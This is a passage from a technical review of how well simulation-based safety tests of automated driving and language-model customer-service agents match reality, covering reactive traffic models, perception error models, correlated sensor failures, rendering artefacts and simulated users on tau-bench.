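The simplest reactive agents follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the car-following formula that SUMO's vehicles used in the Michigan comparison. nuPlan, a widely used simulator built from about 1,300 hours of recorded driving, also uses IDM for its standard reactive traffic. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), nuPlan's designers did not make pedestrians and cyclists reactive, because these road users are often uncooperative and hard to model. So a "reactive" nuPlan run can still contain a replayed pedestrian who walks into a stationary car.

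Montali and colleagues consider replayed vehicles far too aggressive, because they never give way, and IDM vehicles too accommodating. IDM vehicles are too accommodating within a lane, but Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Planners Meet Reality* that they respond only to the vehicle ahead. They ignore a car that is trying to move over from the next lane, then brake too hard once it arrives. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) report consistent results in *nuPlan-R*. In eight-second simulations of difficult scenes, IDM vehicles collided less often with each other than replayed ones did (0.17% against 0.40%) but more often with the tested vehicle (2.33% against 1.53%). Car-following rules can therefore make a simulated failure rate too low on an open road and too high where lanes merge.

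Developers also adapt planners to the traffic they expect in the test. *Driving is a Game* (2025) presents a planner with an extra filter for tests against IDM traffic. The filter assumes that other cars hold their speed, which fits IDM vehicles better than human drivers. On 30 lane-change scenes, an existing planner that makes the same assumption scored 84 out of 100 with IDM traffic and 63 with learned traffic.

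### Two learned traffic models that disagree

Learned agents can respond to vehicles on all sides. Hagedorn and colleagues replaced nuPlan's IDM vehicles with SMART, a token model. Peng and colleagues used a diffusion model for only the vehicles interacting most strongly with the tested one and left the rest on replay. Both groups ran several of the same planners on Test14-hard, a set of difficult nuPlan scenes. The score runs from 0 to 100 and increases with progress, comfort and safe distances. A scene scores zero if the tested vehicle causes a collision or leaves the road.

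| System under test | IDM traffic | SMART traffic | Diffusion and replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | 69 | 64 | 86 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based planner) | 76 | 74 | 67 |
| PlanTF (learned planner) | 59 | 58 | 73 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned planner) | 68 | 63 | 76 |

The IDM column comes from Hagedorn and colleagues, and the other group's IDM scores are all within 1.5 points of it. The two groups' results differ much more in the new traffic, where PDM-Closed beats PlanTF by 16 points with SMART but loses to it by 6 with the mixed traffic. Each group argues that its traffic is more realistic than IDM and so gives a fairer picture of the planners, but at most one of them can be right about which of these two planners is better.

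The first row suggests a reason. The vehicle in that row drives the recorded human path regardless of the traffic, so its score depends only on how well the traffic fits that path. Traffic that stays close to the recording will fit well, and the mixed traffic keeps part of the recording unchanged. Staying close to the recording would also favour planners trained to imitate human drivers, which tend to stay near the recorded path. Greater realism may also explain some of the improvement, but the scores alone are not enough to separate the two explanations.

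### What realism scores measure

Researchers usually cite Waymo's benchmark as evidence that learned traffic models are realistic. For each feature, such as speed, the evaluators build a histogram from a model's 32 simulated versions of a scene and look up the probability of the recorded value. They average the logarithms of these probabilities over time, then combine the results for all features into a weighted score between 0 and 1.

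A score of 1 is unattainable in practice. When Montali and colleagues entered 32 copies of the recording itself, the entry scored 0.722. The best model in 2023 scored 0.645, and vehicles that held their speed and direction scored 0.287. The organisers revise the formula every year, so scores from different years are not directly comparable. The 2025 version, for example, added a measure of traffic-light violations, according to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025). Under the 2024 version, SUMO scored 0.653 in Liang's tests, compared with 0.76 for SMART.

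The benchmark rewards models for avoiding collisions, which is a problem for anyone estimating a failure rate. The recordings contain almost no collisions, so a model scores best on this feature if none of its 32 versions contains one either. Some entrants designed their models accordingly, including one that generated many possible futures and rejected those with collisions. Montali and colleagues warn that this excludes rare events that do happen, since some drivers are distracted, and that it can remove crashes caused by the tested vehicle.

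A high overall score does not guarantee few collisions, though. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares a version of SMART with agents that learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves. SMART scored higher on realism (0.755 against 0.725) but had a worse collision rate.

### ReactSim-Bench

Another gap in Waymo's benchmark is that entrants supply the model for both the self-driving car and the traffic, so the car tends to behave much as the traffic model predicts. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the car behaves differently.

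The 2,636 test scenes are built from nuPlan recordings. In each, the self-driving car follows a fixed path that differs from the recorded one. It changes speed in 937 scenes, takes a different direction in 799 and shifts sideways in 900, for example by changing lanes. A planner proposed 16 paths per scene. Software filtered out those that were impossible, too close to the recording or unlikely to affect anyone, and people checked the rest. The chosen path had to create a conflict that the other drivers could reasonably avoid. With replayed traffic, the car is in at least one collision in 83% of the scenes.

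The traffic model then controls the other road users for eight seconds without being given the car's future path. The table shows the average number that collide with the car through their own fault. It also shows the result when the model drives every vehicle, as in Waymo's benchmark, and how far the simulated vehicles then stray from the recording.

| Traffic | Collisions per scene, car on a new path | Collisions per scene, model drives all | Distance from recording |
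|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 0.983 | – | – |
| CTG (diffusion) | 0.620 | 0.253 | 1.94 m |
| VBD (diffusion) | 0.228 | 0.082 | 1.16 m |
| MTR (motion predictor) | 0.146 | 0.078 | 2.55 m |
| CATK (tokens) | 0.143 | 0.010 | 0.80 m |
| SMART (tokens) | 0.142 | 0.013 | 0.80 m |
| TrajTok (tokens) | 0.141 | 0.010 | 0.83 m |

All the learned models react better than replay. But the three token models have 11 to 15 times as many collisions when the car departs from the recording as when the models control the car. In one scene, the car joins a main road from a ramp earlier than it did in the recording. The vehicle behind it slows in time under TrajTok and brakes too little under CATK. Under CTG, that vehicle stays close to its recorded movement and hits the car. Learned traffic can therefore produce the same kind of false crash as replay, though less often.

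Zhang and colleagues conclude that a more realistic traffic model does not necessarily react better, and give two examples. The first is convincing, because MTR is less realistic than CTG by both of their measures but has less than a quarter as many collisions. In the second, CATK is more realistic than SMART but reacts slightly worse, by about two collisions in 2,636 scenes, which could easily be chance. The three most realistic of the six models also react best, so realism scores are still useful for ruling out poor models.

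The researchers selected scenes in which somebody has to react, so the count of 0.14 is not a crash rate for ordinary traffic. The car also never takes evasive action, although a real system under test might. On the other hand, some of the successful reactions may be unrealistically good. SMART's vehicles exceeded an acceleration or braking limit of 6 m/s² in 9.7% of time steps, compared with 0.16% for recorded vehicles.

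The models in the table updated their plans twice a second. Updating more often generally improved reactions, although for some models it also let small errors build up. A tester should therefore report the update rate along with the name of the traffic model.

### Pseudo-simulation

Closed-loop simulation, in which each action by the tested system affects what it encounters next, is slow, especially for systems that need a newly rendered camera image at every step. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) instead prepare a limited set of situations in advance.

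The test has two stages. In the first, the system receives a recorded scene and plans four seconds of driving, which the simulator carries out without letting it revise the plan. This gives a score s₁ and an end position. The second stage starts from several prepared positions around the place that the human driver had reached after four seconds. They are up to two metres to either side and at five-metre intervals along the road. The system plans another four seconds from each. If d_i is the distance from the system's own end position to prepared position i, and s₂ᵢ is the score from there, the final score is

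s = s₁ × Σ w_i s₂ᵢ / Σ w_i, with w_i = exp(−d_i²/2σ²)

The positions nearest to where the system ended up therefore count most. For example, the score of a system that drifts left depends on how well it recovers from being too far left. The method needs about 13 plans per scene, compared with 80 for an eight-second closed-loop run.

Cao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between the results and nuPlan's closed-loop scores across 83 planners, compared with 0.83 for a single-stage test. The higher correlation is good enough for checking whether a change to a planner is worth a full simulation, but it does not validate a failure rate.

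Two tests would correlate perfectly if one gave every planner ten times the failure rate of the other, so a high correlation doesn't show that the failure rates are accurate. Here, pseudo-simulation gave lower scores on average than the closed-loop tests.

Rare failures also barely affect the scores. A crash reduces a scene's score to zero, so raising the crash probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ lowers the average by less than 0.01 points out of 100. The comparison used 244 recorded scenes, so even one crash would be unlikely at either rate.

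Even when the correlation across very different planners is high, the errors for individual planners can be large. The 83 planners ranged from ones that keep the vehicle's motion constant to trained neural networks, and many were variants of the same few designs. If their closed-loop scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, a correlation of 0.89 would leave a typical prediction error of about 9 points. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports a similar rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM, an earlier single-stage test with replayed traffic, and the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive. That comparison included only eight systems, yet the one ranked third on NAVSIM came fifth on Bench2Drive.

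The closed-loop scores also come from a simulator. Both methods in the 83-planner comparison used rule-based traffic, so errors in that traffic could affect both scores in the same way and leave the correlation high. Cao and colleagues state that they do not claim a correlation with real-world performance.

### Traffic that never makes mistakes

Suppose a tested car brakes hard for no reason once every 1,000 miles while another car is close behind, and one real driver in 1,000 reacts too late to avoid a collision. The true rate of these crashes is 10⁻⁶ per mile. In replay, if the recorded follower held its speed, every such event ends in a crash and the rate is 10⁻³. If the simulated follower always stops in time, the rate is zero. If a learned follower failed as often as the best models in ReactSim-Bench, 14% of the time, the rate would be 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is 140 times the true rate.

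In ReactSim-Bench, fewer collisions are better and zero is a perfect count. Estimating a failure rate, however, requires a follower that fails once in 1,000 times, so rates of zero and 0.14 are both wrong. The benchmark provides no human collision rate for its scenes, so it cannot be used to check whether a model collides at the right rate.

Even a model that has learned a realistic range of behaviour may not produce it in a test. Hagedorn and colleagues made their simulations repeatable by always choosing SMART's most probable next movement. If the model gives late braking a probability of 0.001, the simulation will almost never include it. This method is reasonable for comparing planners, but estimating a failure rate requires random draws from the model and human errors that last for a realistic time.

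### Choosing between them

Replay is suitable for studying the first moments after the tested car departs from its recorded path, before other road users could have responded. If a pedestrian steps out 1.5 seconds before a possible impact, the pedestrian's recorded movement is probably realistic whether or not the tested car brakes. Replay is also useful for checking that a software update still handles an old incident, provided the new version stays close to the recorded path.

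Yadav and Meisen train their driving model with reactive agents but test it on replay. They argue that with reactive agents in the test, the results would depend on the quality of the traffic model as well as the quality of the driving. Replay makes a test easier to reproduce, but it biases the results against systems that depart from the recorded path. Their training method teaches the model to return to that path. Part of the measured reduction in collisions, up to 79.5% on one dataset, may therefore come from avoiding crashes that happen only because replayed traffic does not react.

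Estimating the failure rate of a system that changes lanes, merges or negotiates at junctions requires reactive agents. *MixSim* (2023) offers one compromise, keeping each vehicle's recorded route but letting a learned model decide how to drive along it. This preserves the real mix of turns and exits while allowing a following car to brake. It works less well when the tested vehicle's behaviour would make another driver choose a different route.

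A benchmark's label does not always reliably show whether its traffic reacts. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes Bench2Drive's traffic as reactive, whereas Peng and colleagues list it as non-reactive. It is safer to check the settings for each type of road user.

Testers can also record how far the tested vehicle was from its logged path at each crash, and which vehicle failed to respond. If most crashes happen far from that path and involve a replayed car hitting the tested one from behind, the failure rate mainly reflects the replayed cars' inability to react. Rerunning those scenes with two different reactive models gives a rough idea of how much of the rate depends on how the traffic is simulated.

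## Modelling sensor and perception errors

In the Michigan tests, Autoware received the true position of every other vehicle. On the road, a driving system must estimate those positions from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The system sometimes misplaces a vehicle, misses one or reports one that is not there. Several of the nominal models described earlier represent these errors as independent Gaussian noise on position. This representation leaves out missed vehicles and the tendency of errors to persist over time, which can change a failure probability by a factor of hundreds of millions.

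### Rendering sensor data or adding errors to the object list

A tester can render synthetic sensor data, such as camera images of the simulated scene, and run the real perception software on them. Alternatively, the tester can skip the sensors and add errors to the simulator's list of true objects. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, write this second approach as

perceived objects = W + E

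where W is the true list and E is the error. A perception error model is a statistical model of E, and the planner receives its output as if it came from real sensors.

Rendering images takes far more computing than using a perception error model, and perception software may behave differently on synthetic images than on real ones. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) argue in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* that photorealism may be unnecessary as long as simulated perception is as accurate as real perception in the same situations. But a perception error model contains only the kinds of error its designers thought to include. It also works only for systems that pass a list of objects from perception to planning, not for a neural network that turns camera images directly into a path.

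With either approach, the tester needs a run with perfect perception for comparison. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tests two planners, first with the output of real object detectors and then with the true objects. Given the true objects, one planner succeeded in 89.7% of events and the other in 56.8%, so better perception alone could not make the second planner safe. The other road users replayed their recorded movements, which may have caused some of the remaining failures.

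### Building a perception error model

Piazzoni and colleagues (2023) ran sensor data from nuScenes through the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. nuScenes is a public set of 1,000 recordings from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. Its annotations mark the real objects at half-second intervals, so each of these moments has a list of the real objects and a list of the objects Apollo perceived.

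The first step is to match detections to annotated objects. The study allowed a match if a detection lay within 10 metres of an annotated object, and counted an object without a match as a miss. The limit affects every later step. A detection 8 metres off counts as a position error under a 10-metre limit, but as a miss and a false detection under a 2-metre limit.

The next step divides the objects into cells by distance (in 10-metre rings), direction (in 30-degree sectors) and visibility (four levels, by how much of the object is hidden). Each cell has seven parameters. Two are transition probabilities, which give the chance that a detected object is still detected at the next time step and the chance that a missed object reappears. The other five are the two means, two standard deviations and correlation of a normal distribution of errors in distance and angle.

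This gives 480 cells and 3,360 parameters out to 100 metres, and some cells contain few objects or none. The fit therefore pulls each cell's parameters towards those of its neighbours, most strongly where data are scarce. A cell with no data gets its neighbours' average, which is a guess about situations the recordings do not cover.

The transition probabilities apply to steps of half a second. If a simulator applied them ten times a second without converting them, runs of misses would last, on average, a fifth as long as they should.

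This model lets misses persist but draws a new position error at every step. Real position errors can persist too, as when a camera system misjudges the distance to a truck for as long as the truck is in view. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats such a bias as a separate type of error from measurement noise. Averaging ten successive positions reduces independent errors by a factor of about three but leaves a constant bias unchanged. Independent errors are worse for speed estimates. If they are 1 metre and readings are a tenth of a second apart, the speed calculated from two successive positions is off by about 14 m/s, whereas a constant bias cancels out.

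Piazzoni and colleagues consider a perception error model valid only if the vehicle behaves as it would with its real perception system. Checking this for a model fitted to real recordings requires physical tests. Comparing the distributions of simulated and recorded errors is easier, but they think it is less effective.

### What the first experiments found

An earlier study, *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020), used hand-made error models to find out which errors matter. In one test, Apollo followed another vehicle towards a red light while the error model made that vehicle disappear from Apollo's perception at random. The researchers varied how often Apollo detected the vehicle and how long each gap in detection lasted. Detecting it more often reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%,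 and the length of the gaps had a much larger effect.

In a test with a pedestrian crossing the road, Apollo detected the pedestrian in every frame but sometimes lost track of them and treated them as a new object. As the probability of this approached 50% per frame, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake. Brief, frequent interruptions were dangerous when the paths crossed, although they had been fairly harmless behind a lead vehicle, which was always in Apollo's path. The same perception errors can therefore produce very different failure rates in different scenarios.

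The 2023 study compared three sensor set-ups, running 500 simulations of each in every scenario. With only the camera, the car came within a metre of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99.2% of runs, and within a metre of a lead vehicle in 61.6%. With lidar alone, or all the sensors together, it never came that close to either. The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the other two did, but its position errors were so large that Apollo did not predict the collision. Because the model draws these errors independently, its speed estimates may have been worse than those of a real camera system. Having no close encounters in 500 runs is compatible with a probability of up to 0.6%, so the results cannot show whether adding the other sensors to lidar improves safety.

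### Misses that persist

Suppose that a detector misses a vehicle in 10% of frames and that a crash requires ten consecutive misses. If misses are independent, the probability of missing the vehicle in all ten frames of a given window is 10⁻¹⁰. If each miss has a 0.9 probability of being followed by another, that probability rises to 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.04. The detector still misses 10% of frames overall, because runs of misses are longer but start less often.

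| Probability that a miss follows a miss | Average length of a run of misses | Probability of ten misses in a given window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (independent) | 1.1 frames | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.3 | 1.4 frames | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.5 | 2 frames | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.7 | 3.3 frames | 4.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.9 | 10 frames | 3.9 × 10⁻² |

The detector's average accuracy is the same in every row, so a benchmark that reports only accuracy cannot distinguish the rows. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives a realistic version of the example, in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The car's tracking software, which links detections over time, drops an object after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. *The missing link* (2021) proposes that a safety case should state how the probability of such a sequence follows from the error rates of single frames,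 with a separate formula for each set of conditions if necessary.

*Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) points out that a detector tends to repeat its mistakes when its input barely changes, so misses are likely to persist. In one of the paper's recordings, a lidar detector misses a car for three frames, probably because the car is distant and its black surface absorbs the laser pulses. Suppose the tracking software had given the car a 99.9% probability of existing. If the software models misses as independent, with a 5% chance in each frame, that probability falls to 11% after the three misses. If it allows for persistence, the probability falls only to 87.5%. Allowing for persistent errors improved tracking for all three detectors that Motro and Ghosh tested, which is evidence that such errors are common in real data.

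A model with only two transition probabilities can still underestimate long runs. Suppose a detector misses 5% of vehicles throughout an encounter and misses the rest independently in 5.3% of frames. The overall miss rate is again 10%, and a miss follows a miss with probability 0.53. A two-state model fitted to these data gives a probability of 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ for ten consecutive misses, but the true value is 0.05, about 160 times higher. To avoid this error, a tester can randomly draw how hard each simulated vehicle is to detect, keep that value fixed for the encounter, and compare the lengths of simulated and recorded runs of misses. The comparison should allow for 20-second recordings cutting off the longest runs.

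### Sampling rare perception failures

Innes and Ramamoorthy combined a perception error model with importance sampling. They trained a small neural network to predict whether a camera-based detector would miss an obstacle, given its type, position, angle and occlusion. The training data were 37,498 obstacles from KITTI, a public set of traffic images. They then simulated a car that was travelling at 70 km/h, 15 metres behind another, and had to brake when the car ahead stopped.

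No crash occurred in 10,000 crude Monte Carlo runs. The importance sampler learned to produce missed detections mainly at short distances, where they matter, and estimated a crash probability of 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵, with a standard error of 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. A simpler sampler made the detector miss half of all frames. Crashes occurred in 77 of its 100 runs, but its estimate was 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ because the crashes included many unnecessary misses, which made their likelihood ratios tiny. Its standard error was only 18% of its estimate, which could have misled a tester who had no other estimate to compare it with.

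The better estimate still multiplies the miss probabilities of successive frames, which assumes that misses are independent given the obstacle's type, position, angle and occlusion. These properties change slowly, so the model captures some of the persistence of misses from frame to frame. But when Innes and Ramamoorthy tested the network on new data, it gave a missed obstacle a higher miss probability than a detected one only 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The model therefore omits much of what makes an obstacle hard to detect. Innes and Ramamoorthy mention time of day, weather and reflections from the road. If one lead car in a million were undetectable throughout the encounter for such a reason, the crash probability would be about 10⁻⁶, or 200 million times their estimate.

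Neither this model nor the one from 2023 includes false detections, which can make a car brake unnecessarily. Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) include them in *EMPERROR* by training a neural network to generate all the detections in a scene together, so errors can also affect several objects at once, such as a row of parked cars. They tested a planner with three real camera-based detectors and with the network's imitation of each. The planner's path for the next three seconds led to a collision in 3.40%, 3.20% and 3.40% of scenes with the real detectors, and in 3.56%, 3.36% and 3.58% with the corresponding imitations.

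This is a better check than comparing error distributions because it compares the planner's behaviour, but it provides little evidence about rare failures. The imitations used the network's most probable errors instead of random draws, and each scene covered a single moment, so the check did not cover how errors persist over time.

Hanselmann and colleagues also searched for plausible errors that would cause a collision. For one detector, the errors they found raised the collision rate from 3.36% to 6.20%. They kept each of the network's internal random variables within three standard deviations of its mean, but a combination of hundreds of such values can still be extremely improbable. A tester therefore cannot use the 6.20% as a failure probability, although it is evidence that the planner is vulnerable.

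### Errors shared between sensors

Developers often rely on a second sensor to catch what the first one misses. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues for separate sensing subsystems instead of a single one that needs every sensor to work. For example, one subsystem could drive safely with only radar and lidar. If two subsystems fail independently, each with probability p, both fail with probability p².

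Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) explain in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* that independence would also greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸ takes about 300 million trials without a failure. If the system consists of two independent subsystems, a tester only needs to show that each fails less than once in 10,000 trials, which takes about 37,000 trials per subsystem.

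If the failures have correlation ρ, the probability that both subsystems fail is

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two perception failures each have probability p = 0.001, the probability that both occur is 10⁻⁶ when they are independent, 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ when their correlation is 0.01 and 6 × 10⁻⁴ when it is 0.6. A correlation of 0.01 is too small to notice in most datasets, but it multiplies the probability of joint failure by 11.

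Gottschalk and colleagues found correlations close to 0.6 between neural networks that classified simple images, even when the networks had different designs and training data. Showing each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit, to represent different sensors, reduced the correlation but did not remove it. Real cameras and lidars differ more than these views do, so the 0.6 figure may not apply to them, but the experiments give a strong reason not to assume independence without measuring it.

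Some shared causes are easy to identify. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* notes that radar and lidar software can both struggle to separate a stationary object from the background, so both may miss the same stopped vehicle. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) considers independence a reasonable assumption when, for example, sunlight blinds a camera but leaves radar unaffected. The assumption is less reasonable for software faults that delay data before the system combines it, or for calibration faults that shift measured positions while each sensor still appears to work normally. A tester can model such causes by first sampling the shared condition, such as a calibration fault, then sampling each sensor's errors given that condition.

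### Errors in the most dangerous scenes

Perception errors are also more harmful if they tend to occur in dangerous situations. Suppose 1% of encounters occur in heavy rain at night. In those encounters, the system misses a hazard with probability 0.1, and half of the misses end in a crash. In all other encounters, it misses a hazard with probability 0.001, and 1% of the misses end in a crash. The crash probability per encounter is then 5.1 × 10⁻⁴. A tester who averaged the miss probability and the chance that a miss causes a crash separately over all encounters, then multiplied the two averages, would get 3.0 × 10⁻⁵, which is too low by a factor of 17.

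Perception error rates can differ greatly between weather conditions. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) injects detection errors with probabilities of 0.25 to 0.60 to approximate bad weather. A perception error model conditioned only on distance, direction and occlusion averages over the weather in its recordings, so adding rain to the simulation will not make its errors more frequent.

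In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), Popov, Strigini and colleagues used recorded human driving to model how often a car enters situations that require braking. They found that the same probability of overlooking a hazard led to more serious accidents in fast driving between intersections than in fast driving through them. They assumed this probability was the same in every situation, although they acknowledge that an especially hazardous environment may also be especially hard to perceive.

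### Mistakes in the ground truth

Fitting a miss rate this way assumes that the annotations are correct. If one annotated box in 200 contains no real object, even a perfect detector appears to miss 0.5% of objects. A real miss rate of 0.01% would then be impossible to measure. These false misses can also persist, since an annotator may carry the same mistaken box through a whole recording.

Annotators' omissions bias the result in the other direction. Annotators often work from the vehicle's own sensor recordings, so they may overlook a pedestrian who is nearly invisible in the images and lidar data. If the detector overlooks the same pedestrian, the comparison records no miss, so the fitted miss rate is too low for the people who are hardest to see. If the detector finds the pedestrian, the comparison records a false detection.

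An independent reference reduces this problem. Piazzoni and colleagues cite a study that recorded road users' true positions from a drone and compared them with the output of a lidar-based system. A tester without a drone can have people recheck a sample of apparent misses, but must also search places where neither the annotators nor the detector reported anything to find objects that both missed.

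### How the drawing of other vehicles changes the result

Rendering avoids having to specify each type of error, but it can introduce errors that no real sensor would make. Many simulators now reconstruct scenes from driving recordings by 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged blobs that can be rendered from new viewpoints. A recording usually shows only some sides of each vehicle. If a vehicle leaves its recorded path, the simulated camera may capture a side that was never recorded, and the vehicle can appear distorted or incomplete.

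*RECAST* (Zhao, Liao et al., 2026) measured how much this affects a planner that works from camera images. Its system generates a complete vehicle from a single recorded image and places it in the reconstructed scene. The tests used nine scenes from Waymo's public recordings. In each scene, one other vehicle cut in, approached from the opposite direction or stood still facing the tested car. With two settings for each of these three behaviours, this made 54 runs of 16 seconds.

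The no-collision rate was the percentage of runs in which the two vehicles' outlines never overlapped, regardless of fault. The planner, the other vehicle's movements and the outlines used to detect collisions were the same for every way of drawing the vehicle.

| How the simulator drew the other vehicle | Runs without a collision, Street Gaussians scenes | Runs without a collision, OmniRe scenes |
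|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed from the recording | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 19 of 54 (35.2%) |
| Completed by TRELLIS | 33 of 54 (61.1%) | 32 of 54 (59.3%) |
| Completed by Asset Harvester | 30 of 54 (55.6%) | 33 of 54 (61.1%) |
| Completed by RECAST | 34 of 54 (63.0%) | – |

Street Gaussians and OmniRe reconstruct scenes, and TRELLIS and Asset Harvester generate complete objects from images. Replacing the reconstructed vehicle with a complete one from RECAST reduced the number of runs with a collision from 42 to 20. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in no-collision rates is 26 to 56 percentage points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, RECAST did better than TRELLIS by only one run, so the experiment is strong evidence for drawing complete vehicles but not for preferring RECAST.

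The experiment does not show that 63.0% is the right figure, because it includes no comparison with real driving. Scores for image realism cannot replace that comparison. The vehicles reconstructed by OmniRe scored worse than those from Street Gaussians on overall resemblance to real images, yet the planner avoided collisions more often with the OmniRe vehicles.

A more direct check is to run the perception software on real and rendered images of the same moments, and compare how often it misses objects, how large its position errors are, and how long these errors last. This works only near the recorded viewpoints, where rendering is most accurate. Checking viewpoints farther away requires a second recording of the same scene, for example from another car or a staged encounter on a test track.

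## Simulated users and replayed conversations for language-model agents

For a language-model agent, such as a customer-service assistant that can look up and change orders, the disturbances are what users write, what the agent's tools return (for example, a search result or a database error), and the mix of requests it receives. Testers can have a second language model play the user, which resembles reactive traffic in a driving simulation, or replay recorded conversations, which resembles log replay.

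If c_t is the user's message at turn t and x_t is the agent's reply, the probability of a conversation is

p(c₁) × π(x₁|c₁) × u(c₂|c₁, x₁) × π(x₂|c₁, x₁, c₂) × …

Here π is the agent, which samples its words from probabilities it computes. The nominal model consists of p(c₁), the distribution of opening requests, and u, which describes how users respond. Tool responses add further factors of the same kind. A developer can compute π exactly but has to assume or estimate p(c₁) and u.

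### Changing only the simulated user

Two 2026 studies of simulated users build on τ-bench, a benchmark of 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service tasks. A language model plays a customer with a goal, such as returning an item, and chats with the agent, which must follow company policy and use tools to change a database. The agent succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and the customer has received any required information.

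*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on the retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer.

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate | Agent's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 32.2% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% | 28.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 24.1% |

The same agent failed 37% more often when Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer than when Sonnet 4.5 did. Each failure rate is an average of three runs. The difference is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even though it is the largest of six possible comparisons. Sonnet 4.5 may have seen the benchmark during training, and the researchers could not separate the effect of that exposure from the effect of its greater ability.

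People then played the customer in 18 of the retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. The levels were defined by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with GPT-4o as the customer (0%, 20% and so on up to 100%), so the average success rate with simulated customers was 50% by construction. With participants from the United States, it was 45.2%. Although these averages are close, the success rates with people and simulated customers at each level differed by 15.1 points on average. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks at the 0% level and 39.0% of the time on tasks at the 60% level.

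Part of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers selected them. A task with a true success rate of 13% has a 50% chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks at the 0% level were not impossible. Selection does not explain the gap at the 60% level, because the average for all retail tasks was higher than 60%, so selection would tend to understate the true success rates there. But with only three tasks per level, one unusual task can change the result considerably.

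The agent's success also depended on who the customers were. It succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 or over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. The study recruited the two groups in roughly equal numbers, so its overall rate of 45.2% applies to that sample, not to American customers in general. If one in ten of a company's customers spoke AAVE, the weighted rate would be 49.5%, almost exactly the simulated average, even though the simulation was inaccurate for both groups. Customer groups therefore need to be weighted by their real frequency, just as types of traffic encounter do.

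### How simulated customers differ from people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran all 165 τ-bench tasks with 451 people and with 31 language models as customers. The agent, GPT-5.2, failed 36.4% of the time with people and as little as 22.2% of the time with simulated customers. It failed less often with most general-purpose models than with people, but more often with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human-like behaviour. The researchers attribute the higher failure rates to those four models' trouble following the task instructions, not to greater realism.

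The simulated customers were more polite, wrote longer messages, and tended to give all the relevant details at once. The table compares people and GPT-4o in the customer's role.

| Share of customer messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| contain three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| change strategy or propose an alternative | 8.4% | 19.1% |

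In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The person playing the customer answered in fragments and took eight turns, while GPT-4o, in the same role, wrote full sentences and took three.

Telling the model to behave more like a person did not fix this. In a small test on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the agent's success rates also moved further from those it achieved with people.

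The human results are also an imperfect standard. Participants in both studies acted out someone else's request, and a paid participant may overlook a detail that a real customer would care about. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the user, compared with 40.0% of those with simulated customers. Zhou and colleagues used an automated judge to remove conversations with poor role-playing, which excludes careless participants but may also exclude confused ones who resemble real customers.

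The measured failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it scored as successes. Even a perfectly realistic simulated customer would not resolve this disagreement.

All these failures are common, so replacing people with a simulated customer changed the failure rate by a factor of less than two. For rare failures, the factor could be far larger. Suppose an agent cancels the wrong order only after three consecutive customer messages of three words or fewer. If message lengths were independent, 2.4% of three-message sequences from people would meet this condition, but only one in a million from GPT-4o would. The simulated failure rate would then be too low by a factor of about 24,000.

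### Checking the quality of a simulated user

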